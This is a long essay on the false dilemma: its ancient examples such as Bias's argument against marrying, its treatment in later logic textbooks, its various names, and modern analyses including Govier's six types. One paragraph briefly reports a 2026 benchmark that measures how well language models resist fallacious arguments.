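# The false dilemma: its history in logic and the psychology of black-and-white thinking

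## What a false dilemma is, and how Greek and Roman writers explained it

A false dilemma is an argument that presents an incomplete set of options, usually two, as if it were complete. For example, a shop assistant might tell a customer that she can either buy the extended warranty on her washing machine or pay for every repair herself. She does not want to pay for every repair, so she concludes that she should buy the warranty. But the manufacturer may already guarantee the machine for two years, or her home insurance may cover it. Her conclusion follows from the two options she was given, but the argument fails because those were not the only options.

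The University of Arizona's *False Dilemmas*, a chapter of an open textbook, describes a false dilemma as framing a situation as having "only a very limited set of choices" when more exist. The faulty either-or sentence ("you buy the warranty or you pay for every repair") is a false dichotomy, and the false dilemma is the argument built on it. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, and others speak of the either-or or black-or-white fallacy. Many dilemmas are genuine, meaning that the options given really are the only ones and all of them are bad. Palomar College's *False Dilemma*, a page for students, points out that false dilemmas have the same form as genuine ones, which makes the two easy to confuse.

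### The two argument forms

A statement of the form "A or B" is a disjunction. Modern logicians usually read it inclusively, so that it is true if at least one of A and B is true; on the exclusive reading exactly one of them must be. The simplest argument from a disjunction is the disjunctive syllogism:

- A or B. Not A. Therefore B.
- In symbols: A ∨ B, ¬A ⊢ B (∨ for "or", ¬ for "not", ⊢ for "therefore").

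Logicians call an argument valid if true premises would guarantee its conclusion. We can show that this one is valid by checking every case. A and B can each be true or false, which makes four combinations. The first premise rules out the combination in which both are false, and the second rules out the two in which A is true. In the only remaining combination, A is false and B is true, so the conclusion holds.

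The other form is the constructive dilemma:

- A or B. If A then C. If B then D. Therefore C or D.
- In symbols: A ∨ B, A → C, B → D ⊢ C ∨ D.

The fallacies.online page *Constructive dilemma* describes a constructive dilemma as two "if" inferences joined by an "or". At least one of A and B is true. If A is true, then C follows, and if B is true, then D follows, so at least one of C and D is true. Often C and D are the same, so the conclusion is C. Quintilian, a Roman teacher of rhetoric in the first century AD, gives an example in his textbook *Institutio Oratoria*. He says that a man who can endure pain will lie under torture, and so will a man who cannot.

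The warranty argument is a disjunctive syllogism, except that the customer eliminates "pay for every repair" because she finds it unacceptable, rather than because it is false, as in the textbook form. Arguments about what to do commonly take this form, and the elimination works just as well, because if one of two things has to happen and she refuses the second, the first remains.

An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Both forms are valid, so a false dilemma in either form is unsound because it has a false premise, and the premise to suspect is usually the "or". Conces and Walters (2023), in *Something Called the 'False Dilemma Fallacy' (FDF)*, give this as the standard account before proposing a different one. Both forms need the options to be exhaustive, meaning that they leave no possibility out, but the options can overlap.

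### Contraries, contradictories and excluded middle

People accept many incomplete pairs of options because the two options are opposites, and opposites seem to cover every possibility. In the *Symposium*, Plato shows Socrates making this mistake (translated by W.R.M. Lamb in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1925). Socrates recalls a conversation with Diotima, a wise woman from Mantinea, who had led him to admit that Love is not beautiful. He asked whether Love was therefore ugly and bad. She asked whether he thought anything not beautiful must be ugly, and he said he certainly did. She corrected him using another pair, knowledge and ignorance. A person may hold a correct opinion without being able to give a reason for it. Such an opinion falls short of knowledge, but it is hardly ignorance, since it is true. It lies between the two, and there is likewise something between beautiful and ugly.

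In *The Categories*, Aristotle distinguished opposites that have intermediates from those that have none. Grey, sallow and the other colours lie between white and black, but for him any number must be odd or even, and any animal's body must be healthy or diseased. He also noticed that some intermediates have no name. What lies between good and bad, or between just and unjust, is described only as "neither the one nor the other". People presumably forget intermediates most easily when they have no name.

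The modern terms for the distinction are contraries and contradictories. Contraries are two statements that cannot both be true but can both be false, such as "this dog is white" and "this dog is black". Contradictories are two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "this dog is white" and "this dog is not white". In classical logic, the law of excluded middle holds that either a statement or its negation is true, and the law of non-contradiction holds that they cannot both be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) uses the example of a dog, which cannot be both black and white all over but may be neither, to explain why excluded middle applies only to contradictories. Suber's *Non-Contradiction and Excluded Middle*, a 1997 handout for a logic course, summarizes non-contradiction as "not both" and excluded middle as "not neither", and warns that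 people frequently mistake one for the other. A false dichotomy made of contraries seems to result from this confusion. Someone correctly sees that a thing cannot be both white and black, then wrongly concludes that it must be one or the other.

This is why "A or not A" is safe in classical logic and "black or white" is not. It is also why nobody can rescue "black or white" by appealing to excluded middle. Write W for "the dog is white" and K for "the dog is black". Excluded middle gives W ∨ ¬W, and it gives K ∨ ¬K. Put together, these allow four cases:

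- white and black
- white and not black
- black and not white
- neither white nor black

White and black are contraries, so a dog cannot be both, but logic alone still leaves three possibilities: the dog is white, black, or neither. Ruling out "neither" requires the premise ¬W → K, "if the dog is not white, it is black", which in classical logic is equivalent to W ∨ K, the claim in dispute.

Every whole number is either odd or even, but it takes arithmetic to show it. Pairs like this cover every case only when the subject is of the right kind. Aristotle's example is "Socrates is ill" and "Socrates is well". One of these is true if Socrates exists, but both are false if he does not. With "Socrates is ill" and "Socrates is not ill", one is still true and the other false even if he does not exist, since a man who does not exist is not ill.

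Some logicians restrict excluded middle. The intuitionists, mathematicians who follow L.E.J. Brouwer, reject it in reasoning about infinite sets, as Suber explains. Some readers of Aristotle, including Boethius, thought that he gave it up for statements about the future such as "there will be a sea-battle tomorrow", although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is little agreement on the meaning of the chapter where he discusses them. These doubts do not help a person defending "black or white". They reduce the number of "or" statements that excluded middle guarantees, and it never guaranteed that one of two contraries, such as black and white, must apply.

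An argument can still be disputed when its "or" premise is true. The blog post *Horns of a Dilemma* quotes a letter in which Abraham Lincoln defended the Emancipation Proclamation, his order freeing the slaves of the Confederacy. Lincoln wrote that, as law, the proclamation "either is valid, or is not valid". If it was not valid, he argued, there was nothing to retract, and if it was valid, it could no more be retracted than the dead could be brought back to life. No one can dispute the "or" premise, so an opponent would have to dispute the "if" premises, perhaps by observing that legislatures often repeal valid laws. Lincoln would then have to explain why a grant of freedom is different.

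### Bias's argument against marrying

The best worked example from antiquity is in Gellius's *Noctes Atticae*, a Roman miscellany of the second century AD that John C. Rolfe translated into English in 1927. A man asked Bias of Priene, one of the Seven Sages of Greece, whether he should marry or stay single. Bias answered that he was sure to marry a woman either beautiful or ugly. If she was beautiful, he would share her with other men; if she was ugly, she would be a punishment. Neither was desirable, so he should not marry. The Greek words for the two misfortunes, *koinē* and *poinē*, nearly rhyme, which may have contributed more to the saying's fame than its logic did. Bias infers a wife's conduct from her looks and considers only the husband's interests, which reflects a view of women common in his period and shared by the ancient replies to him.

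If the man marries, Bias's reasoning is a constructive dilemma: B ∨ U, B → S, U → P, therefore S ∨ P. Here B is "his wife is beautiful", U is "his wife is ugly", S is "he shares her" and P is "she is a punishment". To conclude "do not marry", Bias also assumes that single life holds nothing as bad, which nobody in Gellius's chapter questions. The man's own question was a genuine either-or, since one either marries or does not, but Bias's first premise, B ∨ U, is a false dichotomy.

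Logicians traditionally call the two options of a dilemma its horns and recognise three ways of replying. The website For the Love of Wisdom lists these as going between the horns by questioning the "or", grabbing the dilemma by the horns by questioning one of the "if" premises, and building a counter-dilemma from the same two starting points.

Favorinus, Gellius's teacher, went between the horns of the dilemma. He said Bias's first premise was not a proper disjunction, because both opposites could be false. Bias had named the extremes of appearance and overlooked "a third possibility also, lying between those two opposites". A woman of average looks, Favorinus argued, avoids both the danger that comes with great beauty and the repulsion that comes with great ugliness. He called such beauty "conjugal", and Gellius thought the reply very wise.

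Favorinus's reply needs both of its parts. A single ordinary-looking woman makes "beautiful or ugly" false, which defeats the argument as Bias stated it. But if ordinary-looking wives also brought misfortune, Bias could add a third horn and give the same advice. For this reason, Palomar College's account of going between the horns requires an alternative that the argument leaves out and that also avoids the bad consequences. Favorinus claims that an ordinary-looking wife will be neither unfaithful nor a punishment, but the only support Gellius offers is a remark from a tragedy by the poet Ennius that women of normal beauty are usually chaste.

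Bias might have tried to save his "or" premise by replacing the contraries with contradictories, so that it read "your wife will be beautiful or not beautiful". The law of excluded middle guarantees that this is true. But his other premise would then have to be "if she is not beautiful, she will be a punishment", which is much harder to believe because it also covers women of ordinary looks. The argument would be no stronger, because the weakness would have moved from the "or" premise to the "if" premise.

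Grabbing the dilemma by the horns means accepting the two options but denying that one of them has the stated consequence. One could reply, for example, that a beautiful wife need not be unfaithful or that an ugly one need not make her husband miserable. Most modern readers would probably give this kind of reply first, but Gellius records no one who did.

Gellius does record a counter-dilemma. Some people turned the argument round: if I marry a beautiful woman, she will not be a punishment, and if I marry an ugly one, I will not have to share her, so I should marry. Gellius found this weak because it doesn't answer the disadvantage Bias mentioned and only claims freedom from a different one. Putting the argument in symbols supports his objection. The counter-dilemma runs B ∨ U, B → ¬P, U → ¬S, therefore ¬P ∨ ¬S, whereas Bias had concluded S ∨ P. The two conclusions are compatible, and together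 they mean that the husband will suffer exactly one of the two misfortunes, which was all Bias needed. The counter-dilemma also keeps Bias's premise that a wife must be either beautiful or ugly, so it does not correct his real mistake.

A counter-dilemma can also contradict the original conclusion. In the notes to his translation of the chapter, *That Bias's syllogism concerning marriage cannot be considered a convertible argument*, Bernstein (2001) retells the case that Gellius had given just before. Euathlus studied rhetoric under Protagoras, paid half the fee and promised the rest when he won his first case. He then took no cases, and Protagoras sued. Protagoras argued that if he won, Euathlus must pay under the verdict, and if he lost, Euathlus would have won his first case and must pay under their agreement. Euathlus replied that if he won, the verdict would free him from paying, and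 if he lost, he would still not have won a case. The conclusions "he must pay" and "he need not pay" cannot both be right, and the jurors declined to give a verdict. The "or" was harmless in both speeches, since each assumed only that one side or the other would win. Each speaker cheated in the "if" premises, by relying on the verdict when it suited him and on the contract when it did not.

### The Stoic standard for "or"

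Favorinus was applying a specific standard when he said that Bias's premise was no proper disjunction, and Gellius explains it in a later book of the *Noctes*. Gellius had gone back to his Greek textbooks to learn logic after finding a Latin commentary too sketchy. His account of "or" comes from the Stoics, whose great logician was Chrysippus in the third century BC. In a true disjunction, exactly one member must be true, the members must conflict with one another, and their negations must also conflict.

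Bobzien (2006), a historian of ancient logic, explains what each condition contributes. If the members conflict, at most one of them is true. If their negations conflict, the negations cannot all be true, so at least one member is. Together the two conditions make it necessary that exactly one member holds, and Bobzien takes the mere count of one true and the rest false to be a minimum that most sources go beyond. The difference matters for Bias. Suppose the man does marry a beautiful woman. Then "beautiful or ugly" has one true member and one false one, and yet it was only luck that it came out so. By the stricter standard it still fails, because "she is not beautiful" and "she is not ugly" could have been true together. (How strong a conflict the Stoics had in mind, logical or merely factual, the surviving texts do not settle.)

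Gellius's example of a failed disjunction is "Either you run or you walk or you stand." A person who is sitting does none of these. His successful example is more instructive because it adds the missing option to a pair of contraries: pleasure is either good or evil, or it is neither good nor evil. Excluded middle yields the same three-part list for black and white. Bobzien notes that the Stoics also held every disjunction of the form "either p or not p" to be true.

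Gellius calls a statement that fails the test a *paradiezeugmenon*, Greek for a pseudo-disjunction. Some Stoics recognised two kinds. In the first, the options exclude each other but don't cover every possibility, as in "beautiful or ugly". In the second, they cover every possibility but can be true together. Bobzien observes that both kinds seem indistinguishable in wording from a genuine disjunction, so a listener cannot detect a false dichotomy from its grammar and has to know something about the subject.

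The Stoic standard is stricter than either argument form requires, since both forms need only that the options be exhaustive. A speech by Cicero that Quintilian quotes shows when the options must also exclude each other. Cicero was defending Cluentius in connection with an earlier trial in which someone had bribed the judges. He argued that the money came either from Cluentius or from Oppianicus, so showing that it did not come from Cluentius would prove that it came from Oppianicus, and showing that it came from Oppianicus would clear Cluentius. The first inference requires that nobody else paid, while the second requires that the two men did not both pay, which an inclusive "or" does not guarantee.

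### Cicero and Quintilian on the option left out

Roman teachers of rhetoric cared about incomplete lists of options because a lawyer who argued from one could immediately lose his case. Cicero describes two kinds of argument from a set of options in *De Inventione*, a handbook he wrote in his youth. In a dilemma, the opponent is refuted whichever alternative he admits. For example, if the man is worthless, why are you his friend, and if he is excellent, why do you accuse him? In an enumeration, the speaker lists several possibilities and rules out all but one, which must then be true. Cicero's example is a defence against a charge of murder. The accused could only have killed out of enmity, fear, hope of gain or a wish to oblige a friend; he had none of these motives; therefore he did not kill. This is a disjunctive syllogism with more than two alternatives, and it proves its conclusion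 only if the list is complete. Cicero supports the list by remarking that nobody undertakes a great crime without a motive. Even if that is true, it does not show that there are only four motives, and the list omits sudden anger, for example.

In discussing refutation, Cicero deals with the two kinds separately. His example of a dilemma comes from verse: if the man is modest, why attack so good a person, and if he is shameless, why accuse someone who does not care? Cicero offers two replies. The first, a counter-dilemma, is that the man deserves accusation either way, since a modest man will take it to heart and a shameless one is not respectable. The second, grasping one horn, is to answer a single branch by saying that a modest man will give up his error once corrected. Cicero does not suggest going between the horns by pointing out that many people are neither modest nor shameless.

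Cicero discusses the missing option under enumeration instead. In his example, an accuser argues, "You have this horse, so you bought it, inherited it, received it as a gift, bred it on your estate or stole it. You did none of the first four, so you stole it." The defendant can answer that he took the horse from the enemy in war, and Cicero says that naming this overlooked possibility disproves the enumeration. The defendant may also show that one of the eliminations was mistaken, for example because he did inherit the horse, or in some cases admit the last alternative, if there is no disgrace in it.

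Cicero did not always apply the lesson to his own examples. To show how a speaker may leave out the proofs of his premises, he gives this argument: we must either live in fear of the Carthaginians, if we leave their power undiminished, or destroy their city; we do not want to live in fear; so we must destroy their city. He does not question whether these are the only two options, though the words "if we leave their power undiminished" suggest a third. Rome might have reduced Carthage's power and left the city standing.

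Quintilian, writing for the courts nearly two centuries later, explicitly warned about this kind of argument. He describes two patterns. In the first, the speaker eliminates every possibility and so destroys the whole claim. For example, you say you lent him money, but you neither had it yourself, nor got it from someone else, nor found it, nor stole it, so you never lent it. In the second, one possibility survives. For example, you claim this slave, but he was not born in your house, and you did not buy him, receive him as a gift, inherit him or capture him in war, so he belongs to someone else. Quintilian says the method is risky because a speaker who omits one alternative loses the whole case and is laughed at. He thought it safer to ask, as Cicero had in his speech for Caecina, "If this is not the point at issue, what is?" A speaker who asks this doesn't have to commit himself to a list,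 and leaves his opponent to come up with the missing option.

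## How the error entered logic textbooks and got its names, from 1662 to 2026

### The *Port-Royal Logic*

Cicero and Quintilian wrote about the missing option as a danger for lawyers. In 1662 two French theologians, Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole, dealt with it in a textbook, *Logic or the Art of Thinking* (translated by Jill Vance Buroker, 1996). Readers call the book the *Port-Royal Logic*, after the abbey at the centre of the theologians' religious movement. Arnauld and Nicole say that when a disjunctive syllogism fails, it is usually because its "or" premise is false, since something lies between the options. They call such premises "false disjunctions" and count them among the most common sources of unsound arguments.

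In their example, we must either obey princes who command something against God's law or revolt against them. One person argues that we must not obey such commands, so we must revolt. Another argues that we must not revolt, so we must obey. Both are wrong, because the first Christians did neither. They refused to break God's law and patiently suffered the consequences. (Arnauld had himself spent several years in hiding after his Jesuit opponents had him summoned to Rome.) The example also provides a way to test the "or" premise, A ∨ B. Anyone who accepts both that we must not obey (¬A) and that we must not revolt (¬B) has contradicted that premise and must reject it.

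In their chapter on dilemmas, Arnauld and Nicole define a dilemma as an argument that divides a whole into parts and concludes about the whole what it has concluded about each part. The "or" premise lists the parts, so it has to include every one. They add that speakers usually leave this premise unstated, since listeners can gather it from the "if" premises. An incomplete list must be harder to notice when it is unstated, because the listener has to reconstruct the "or" premise before questioning it.

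The chapter reuses Bias's argument against marrying, in a milder form and without naming him: a beautiful wife will cause jealousy, and an ugly one will displease her husband. Arnauld and Nicole answer, as Favorinus did, that a woman may be neither beautiful enough to cause jealousy nor ugly enough to displease. They also grasp both horns, a reply that Gellius doesn't record anyone making. A beautiful woman may be so virtuous that no one has reason to suspect her, and an ugly one may have other qualities that please her husband.

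Another of their examples is harder to classify. Some ancient philosophers argued that nobody should fear death, because the soul either perishes with the body and feels nothing, or survives and is happier than before. Montaigne had objected that the soul might survive in torment, and Arnauld and Nicole treat this as a missing option. But one could equally accept that the soul either perishes or survives, since those options cover every case, and reject the premise that if it survives, it will be happier. Whether the false premise is an "or" statement or an "if" statement depends on how we write the argument down.

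### Imperfect enumeration

In the book's second edition, Arnauld and Nicole added a section on "imperfect enumeration" to their chapter on bad reasoning. People commit this error when they fail to consider all the ways a thing could exist or happen. They may rule out only some of the ways and conclude that the thing does not exist, or they may conclude that it exists in one particular way because they overlooked the others. Arnauld and Nicole thought that capable people fell into few errors more easily.

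Arnauld and Nicole took their main examples from Pierre Gassendi, a philosopher who held that there are tiny empty spaces between the particles of matter. Gassendi had noticed that one can force more air into a container that already seems full. He argued that the new air must either occupy the same place as the old, which is impossible, or enter empty gaps between the particles. Arnauld and Nicole replied that he had overlooked a third possibility. A finer kind of matter might fill the gaps and escape through the container's pores as the new air came in.

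Gassendi was right about the gaps. Air consists of molecules with empty space between them, and the finer matter does not exist. His "or" premise was therefore true, and by the usual definition his argument was sound. Yet the criticism was fair, because Gassendi had no grounds for excluding the finer matter. He even believed that heat and light were particles small enough to pass through pores. Arnauld and Nicole were in effect asking that the speaker have good reason to think the list complete, even when the "or" premise is true.

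They didn't always meet this demand themselves. A few chapters earlier they set out an argument, which they credit to St Augustine, that the suffering of children proves original sin. Such suffering could come only from sins in a previous life, from God's lack of power, from God's injustice or from original sin. They reject the first three as impious, which leaves original sin. They give no reason to think that these are the only explanations, and anyone who believes that children fall ill from natural causes, through no one's guilt, will want to add a fifth.

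### What later logicians did with the missing option

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, the *Port-Royal Logic* added two errors, imperfect enumeration and generalising from too few cases, to the traditional catalogue of fallacies. Cicero had already described the first in his example of the horse, but it had not been listed as a fallacy. Isaac Watts mixed the two up in his *Logick* of 1724, where he used "imperfect enumeration" as another name for "false induction", or generalising from insufficient evidence. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill described a class of errors that involve overlooking evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to Port-Royal's faulty enumeration. One of Mill's examples is farmers who trust an almanac's weather forecasts despite its long record of failures.

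Overlooking an option can damage an argument more than overlooking a piece of evidence. One more failed forecast makes the almanac only a little less believable, but the whole case against the man accused of stealing a horse can collapse if he could have acquired it in another way. Logicians also classed the error as one of induction, so people writing about dilemmas were unlikely to pay it much attention.

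Richard Whately, whose *Elements of Logic* helped to revive the study of logic in nineteenth-century Britain, thought that the truth of the "or" premise was outside the scope of logic. In the fourth edition (1831), he complains that Henry Aldrich's older textbook gave rules for dilemmas that concerned only their subject matter. He compares this to telling students of the syllogism to make sure that the first premise is true, and then that the second is. He has a point, since no rule of form can tell us whether a list of options is complete. But students who learn only the forms will not learn to look for the missing option.

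Whately says that an opponent cannot deny both branches of a dilemma, because "it is supposed" that one of them must be true. This assumption is safe in an example he takes from Demosthenes, since Aeschines, by the law of excluded middle, either took part in the public celebrations or did not. Taking part would make him inconsistent, and staying away would make him unpatriotic. The assumption is less secure in another example, in which a man who speaks irreverently of Scripture does so either in jest, and so is not wise, or in earnest, and so is not good. People often speak half in jest, and Whately does not say what we should conclude about them.

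Other logicians were more suspicious of dilemmas. In the textbook chapter *Dilemmas*, Wolf calls them "frequently invalid" and warns that their abuse in rhetoric and jokes makes the dilemma look like a trick rather than a sound form of argument. Since the form is valid, Wolf presumably means that dilemmas often have a false premise.

### The names

People described the error as a fallacy before they agreed on a name for it. *False Dilemmas and Excluded Possibilities*, a page of examples on afterall.net, quotes a 1914 article on Asian immigration from the American magazine *The Survey*. The article says the policy of exclusion rests on a "fundamental fallacy", the assumption that the only possibilities are complete exclusion and complete surrender. It then proposes "a third course", but the quoted passage doesn't give the mistake a specific name.

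In *Straight and Crooked Thinking* (1930), a book for general readers, the psychologist Robert Thouless also describes the error without naming it. Number 26 in his list of thirty-four dishonest tricks in argument is a dilemma that "ignores a continuous series of possibilities between the two extremes presented". This fits Bias's "beautiful or ugly" well but not Cicero's horse, because capture in war is not a point on a scale between buying and stealing.

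Thouless next listed the opposite mistake, the "argument of the beard", in which someone uses the gradual steps between two things to cast doubt on a real difference between them. He also included the trick of recommending a position merely because it lies midway between two extremes. A reader who has learned to look for middle ground needs both warnings, since the middle option may exist and still be wrong.

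Dictionary.com dates the first recorded use of "false dichotomy" to 1870–75, the earliest date found for any of the error's modern names. To a logician or a botanist, "dichotomy" would readily have suggested classification, so we can't tell from the date alone whether the writer was criticising an argument or just a bad classification.

The term "false dilemma" is harder to date. Palomar College's page lists common use on the internet as its source, and the page's compiler could not identify an early source in print. But the term appears to be older than the internet. *False Dilemmas and Excluded Possibilities* includes a passage from Miller's *War in the Twentieth Century* that calls the choice between "universal atomic death" and "complete surrender to Communism" a false dilemma. The wording suggests that the passage was written early in the Cold War.

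The earliest dated source found for the names "either/or fallacy" and "black-or-white fallacy" is the sixth edition of S. Morris Engel's *With Good Reason* (2000), though earlier editions may well have used them. *The Black-or-White Fallacy*, an entry in the online catalogue Fallacy Files, cites Engel and also lists "bifurcation", "bogus dilemma" and "black-and-white fallacy". It prefers "black-or-white" because that name best describes the underlying mistake of treating contraries as contradictories.

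### A common fallacy that is missing from the standard lists

Despite all these names, the false dilemma is missing from the list that many teachers regard as standard, the eighteen informal fallacies explained in Irving Copi's *Introduction to Logic* (1961). Informal fallacies are those that one cannot detect from logical form alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws on Copi for its own survey of fifteen "core" fallacies, which also omits the false dilemma.

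The false dilemma is valid, but that probably isn't why Copi left it out. Begging the question, where the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove, is also valid, and it is on both lists. Many textbooks have defined a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but is not, which would exclude both arguments, but Copi required only that an argument seem "correct" and turn out not to be.

Tradition is a better explanation for the false dilemma's absence from Copi's list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces eleven of his eighteen fallacies to Aristotle and the other seven to a line of "ad" arguments that began with John Locke, such as the *ad hominem*, or attack on the person. The false dilemma has no entry of its own in Aristotle's list of thirteen and is not an "ad" argument. Charles Hamblin, whose *Fallacies* (1970) revived the subject, called the usual textbook chapter "incredibly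 tradition bound", and a list that followed tradition would easily omit the false dilemma.

Aristotle came close to describing the false dilemma in his fallacy of "many questions", which involves asking two questions as if they were one. In one version, a thing is partly good and partly not good, and the questioner asks whether it is all good or all not good. Either answer gets the respondent into trouble, because the two options are contraries and the true answer, "partly", is missing. Copi lists the fallacy as "complex question", but modern textbooks usually illustrate it with a question that presupposes something, such as "Are you still a member of the Ku Klux Klan?"

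Researchers have paid the false dilemma little attention too. In *The Distinction Between False Dilemma and False Disjunctive Syllogism*, Tomić (2021) examined Hansen and Fioret's large 2016 bibliography of work on fallacies. It listed two articles under "false disjunction (dichotomy, alternatives)", one of them Tomić's own, and 90 works on *ad hominem*. The comparison is a little uneven because the 90 works cover six types of *ad hominem*. It also measures what scholars write about, which may have little to do with how often people make the mistake.

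Tomić notes that the 2011 edition of Copi's textbook, by Copi and co-authors, briefly covers a related error, affirming a disjunct, but does not place it among the fallacies. Affirming a disjunct is the inference "A or B; A; therefore not B". It goes wrong when both options can be true, as they could in Cicero's defence of Cluentius.

### How current handbooks differ

Today's handbooks agree on the basic idea of the false dilemma but differ on whether it must involve exactly two options. Bowell and Kemp, quoted in *False Dilemmas and Excluded Possibilities*, define it as limiting an issue to "two mutually exclusive" positions when others are available. Pratt (2010), quoted on the same page, allows any range of possibilities that excludes some other range. Cicero's horse example, which has five options, is therefore a false dilemma under Pratt's definition but not under Bowell and Kemp's.

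The Fallacy Files entry first defines the false dilemma broadly, as any argument that wrongly omits an alternative. Its technical appendix is much stricter. There, an argument with a false premise is normally just unsound, and it is a fallacy only if the "either/or" premise is false for a logical reason, such as confusing contraries with contradictories. Suppose a doctor says that a cough must come from either smoking or an infection, when the patient has asthma. This is a false dilemma by the broad definition. By the strict standard it is only a medical mistake, because a smoker can also have an infection and so the two options are not contraries.

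Authors also put the fallacy in different classes. Engel places it with begging the question among "fallacies of presumption", a category for arguments with false or questionable premises. Tomić reports that Cavender and Kahane mention it only briefly, as a rhetorical device. Palomar College classifies it by how a critic answers the argument. It is an irrelevancy if the critic finds a third option, and a misrepresentation if the critic rejects one of the "if" premises. The marriage argument would then belong to both classes, since Arnauld and Nicole answered it in both ways.

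A textbook example from Kahane and Cavender fits nearly all these accounts. The argument is that our fellow citizens are either good or bad. If they are good, we don't need laws to deter crime, and if they are bad, such laws won't work, so the laws are either unnecessary or useless. This leaves out people who would steal if they didn't fear punishment, and these are the people such laws are meant to deter.

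The practical advice varies in quality. The Fallacy Files entry recommends watching for the phrase "the alternative". Its example is Gerda Reith's remark in the *Guardian* in 2002 that superstition is useful because "the alternative is fatalism". A person can avoid both by acting on the things they can control. *False Dilemmas and Excluded Possibilities* suggests checking whether one option is the negation of the other. "America: love it or leave it" fails this check, while "love it or don't love it" passes. The page says the check is not foolproof, and "odd or even" is a pair it would wrongly flag.

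The University of Arizona's textbook says that if people are debating a topic, there are usually more than two options. This seems doubtful, because people argue over questions with exactly two answers, such as whether a defendant committed a murder. The textbook gives a jury's verdict of guilty or not guilty as an example of a choice with only two options, but adds "or the jury is hung".

In 2026, Shen, Yuan and colleagues used a handbook definition of this kind to label arguments for testing AI language models. *Truth or Sophistry?* describes their benchmark, LoFa, which has 1,952 factual questions and, for each one, computer-written arguments for a wrong answer using each of ten fallacies. They first checked that a model answered correctly and kept its answer when someone merely asserted the wrong one. Then they presented up to three arguments of one type, repeating the question after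 each. With false dilemmas, six older models avoided the wrong answer in 56.5% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 90.9% (DeepSeek-V3) of cases, and each model's score was within four percentage points of its average for all ten fallacies. Shen and colleagues define a false dilemma as restricting the options to two when there are more, and add that even two options may be compatible. This definition leaves out longer incomplete lists such as Cicero's, and it does not require the options to be relevant to the question. In their sample argument, about the most abundant element in the Earth's crust, the reader must "stand with silicon or betray modernity". One can accept the correct answer, oxygen, and still value microchips, so an option is missing. But the choice is also not evidence about the crust, and a model that changes its answer may be responding to the invented facts and emotional pressure in the rest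 of the argument.

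## Which either-or claims are false and which are genuine: the analysis since 2007

Handbooks disagree about the false dilemma partly because an either-or statement can be faulty in several ways, and most handbooks describe only one. In *Two is a Small Number* (2007), Trudy Govier, a Canadian philosopher who studies everyday argument, set out to list the others. She first defined a true dichotomy as a pair of options that are exhaustive (at least one holds) and exclusive (at most one holds). In symbols, X and Y form a true dichotomy if (X ∨ Y) ∧ ¬(X ∧ Y), where ∧ stands for "and".

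Many familiar pairs, such as cat and dog, are mutually exclusive but don't cover every possibility. Following the philosopher Hilary Putnam, Govier calls such a pair a distinction and warns against treating distinctions as dichotomies.

### Six ways to fail the test

Govier finds at least six ways in which a dichotomy can be false:

1. The options are not exhaustive. "People are either winners or losers" leaves out nearly everyone.
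2. The options are not exclusive. Everyone in England lives north of Leeds or south of Newcastle, but people in York do both.
3. The options are neither exhaustive nor exclusive. If someone divides musicians into pianists and composers, Chopin was both and most drummers are neither.
4. The terms are too unclear to sort anything. Govier suggests "nature or nurture" and "fact or value".
5. The thing lies off the scale altogether. It makes little sense to ask whether music from a non-Western tradition is in tune by Western standards, and "somewhat in tune" is no better as an answer.
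6. The matter is indeterminate. If no court has ever ruled on a legal question, there may not yet be an answer to it.

(Govier gives no examples for the second and third, so the towns and the musicians are not hers.)

The last two could also count as failures of exhaustiveness, since neither option applies. Govier separates them because they need a different correction. We can correct "winners or losers" by adding the people in between, but adding a middle category would not correct the music example.

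Her sixth type is the least secure, because it includes cases where the answer is merely unknowable. Plato had either an odd or an even number of hairs when he died, though nobody will ever know which. Her better example is the mental image of someone who glances at a speckled hen. The image contains many speckles but perhaps no definite number of them, in which case neither "odd" nor "even" is correct.

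Affirming a disjunct (A ∨ B, A ⊢ ¬B) is invalid if the "or" is inclusive, because the options can overlap. In an example from Tomić, the premise is that a country either admits as many immigrants as it does now or helps refugees close to the conflicts they are fleeing. From the fact that it helps refugees there, it doesn't follow that it admits fewer immigrants, because a country can do both.

Affirming a disjunct is valid when the "or" is exclusive, and Govier points out that it needs only the "not both" half of that meaning. Suppose a man can afford a trip to Africa or a summer school in Oxford, but not both. If he pays for the summer school, he is not going to Africa, even if he could have spent the money on something else. The inference therefore requires exclusive options, but they need not be exhaustive. The disjunctive syllogism requires exhaustive options, which may overlap.

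### Is the false dilemma a formal fallacy?

Affirming a disjunct is a formal fallacy, meaning that the form of the argument is invalid. On the standard account, the false dilemma is not a formal fallacy, because its form is valid. A small dispute has developed over whether this account is right and which arguments count as false dilemmas.

In papers published in 2013 and 2021, Tomić, a philosopher at Uppsala University, classified the arguments by their form. She reserves "false dilemma" for the constructive dilemma and the destructive dilemma, which concludes that at least one of two claims is false because at least one of their consequences is false (A → C, B → D, ¬C ∨ ¬D ⊢ ¬A ∨ ¬B). She calls a faulty argument of the form "A or B; not A; therefore B" a false disjunctive syllogism. By this classification, Bias's argument against marrying is a false dilemma, but the shop assistant's argument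 for the warranty is not.

Her category is also broader than usual because it includes some dilemmas with a complete set of options and true premises. Suppose schools are going to teach either emotional literacy or virtue. The first would cost a lot and the second would mean rewriting many courses, so schools face either expense or upheaval. This argument may be sound, but it leaves out the benefits, such as less suffering or less aggression. By the more common definition it is one-sided rather than a false dilemma, because no option is missing.

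Conces and Walters kept the usual name for the disjunctive syllogism and challenged the usual explanation of what is wrong with it. In their example, Sweden and Finland could remain vulnerable to Russia (L) or join NATO (N). They cannot remain vulnerable, so they could join NATO. Conces and Walters add an option that the speaker left out, a stronger defence pact between the two countries (B). In the shorter symbols that Tomić later used, the argument becomes L ∨ N ∨ B, ¬L ⊢ N. They then test it with a truth table. Only the rows where L is false matter, since ¬L is a premise:

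| N | B | L ∨ N | L ∨ N ∨ B | Conclusion: N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | true | true |
| false | true | false | true | false |
| false | false | false | false | false |

The expanded argument is invalid because both its premises are true and its conclusion is false in the row where only B is true. Conces and Walters call it the "real argument" and conclude that the false dilemma is a formal fallacy as well as an informal one. They think this is useful in teaching because students can apply the truth tables they have already learned.

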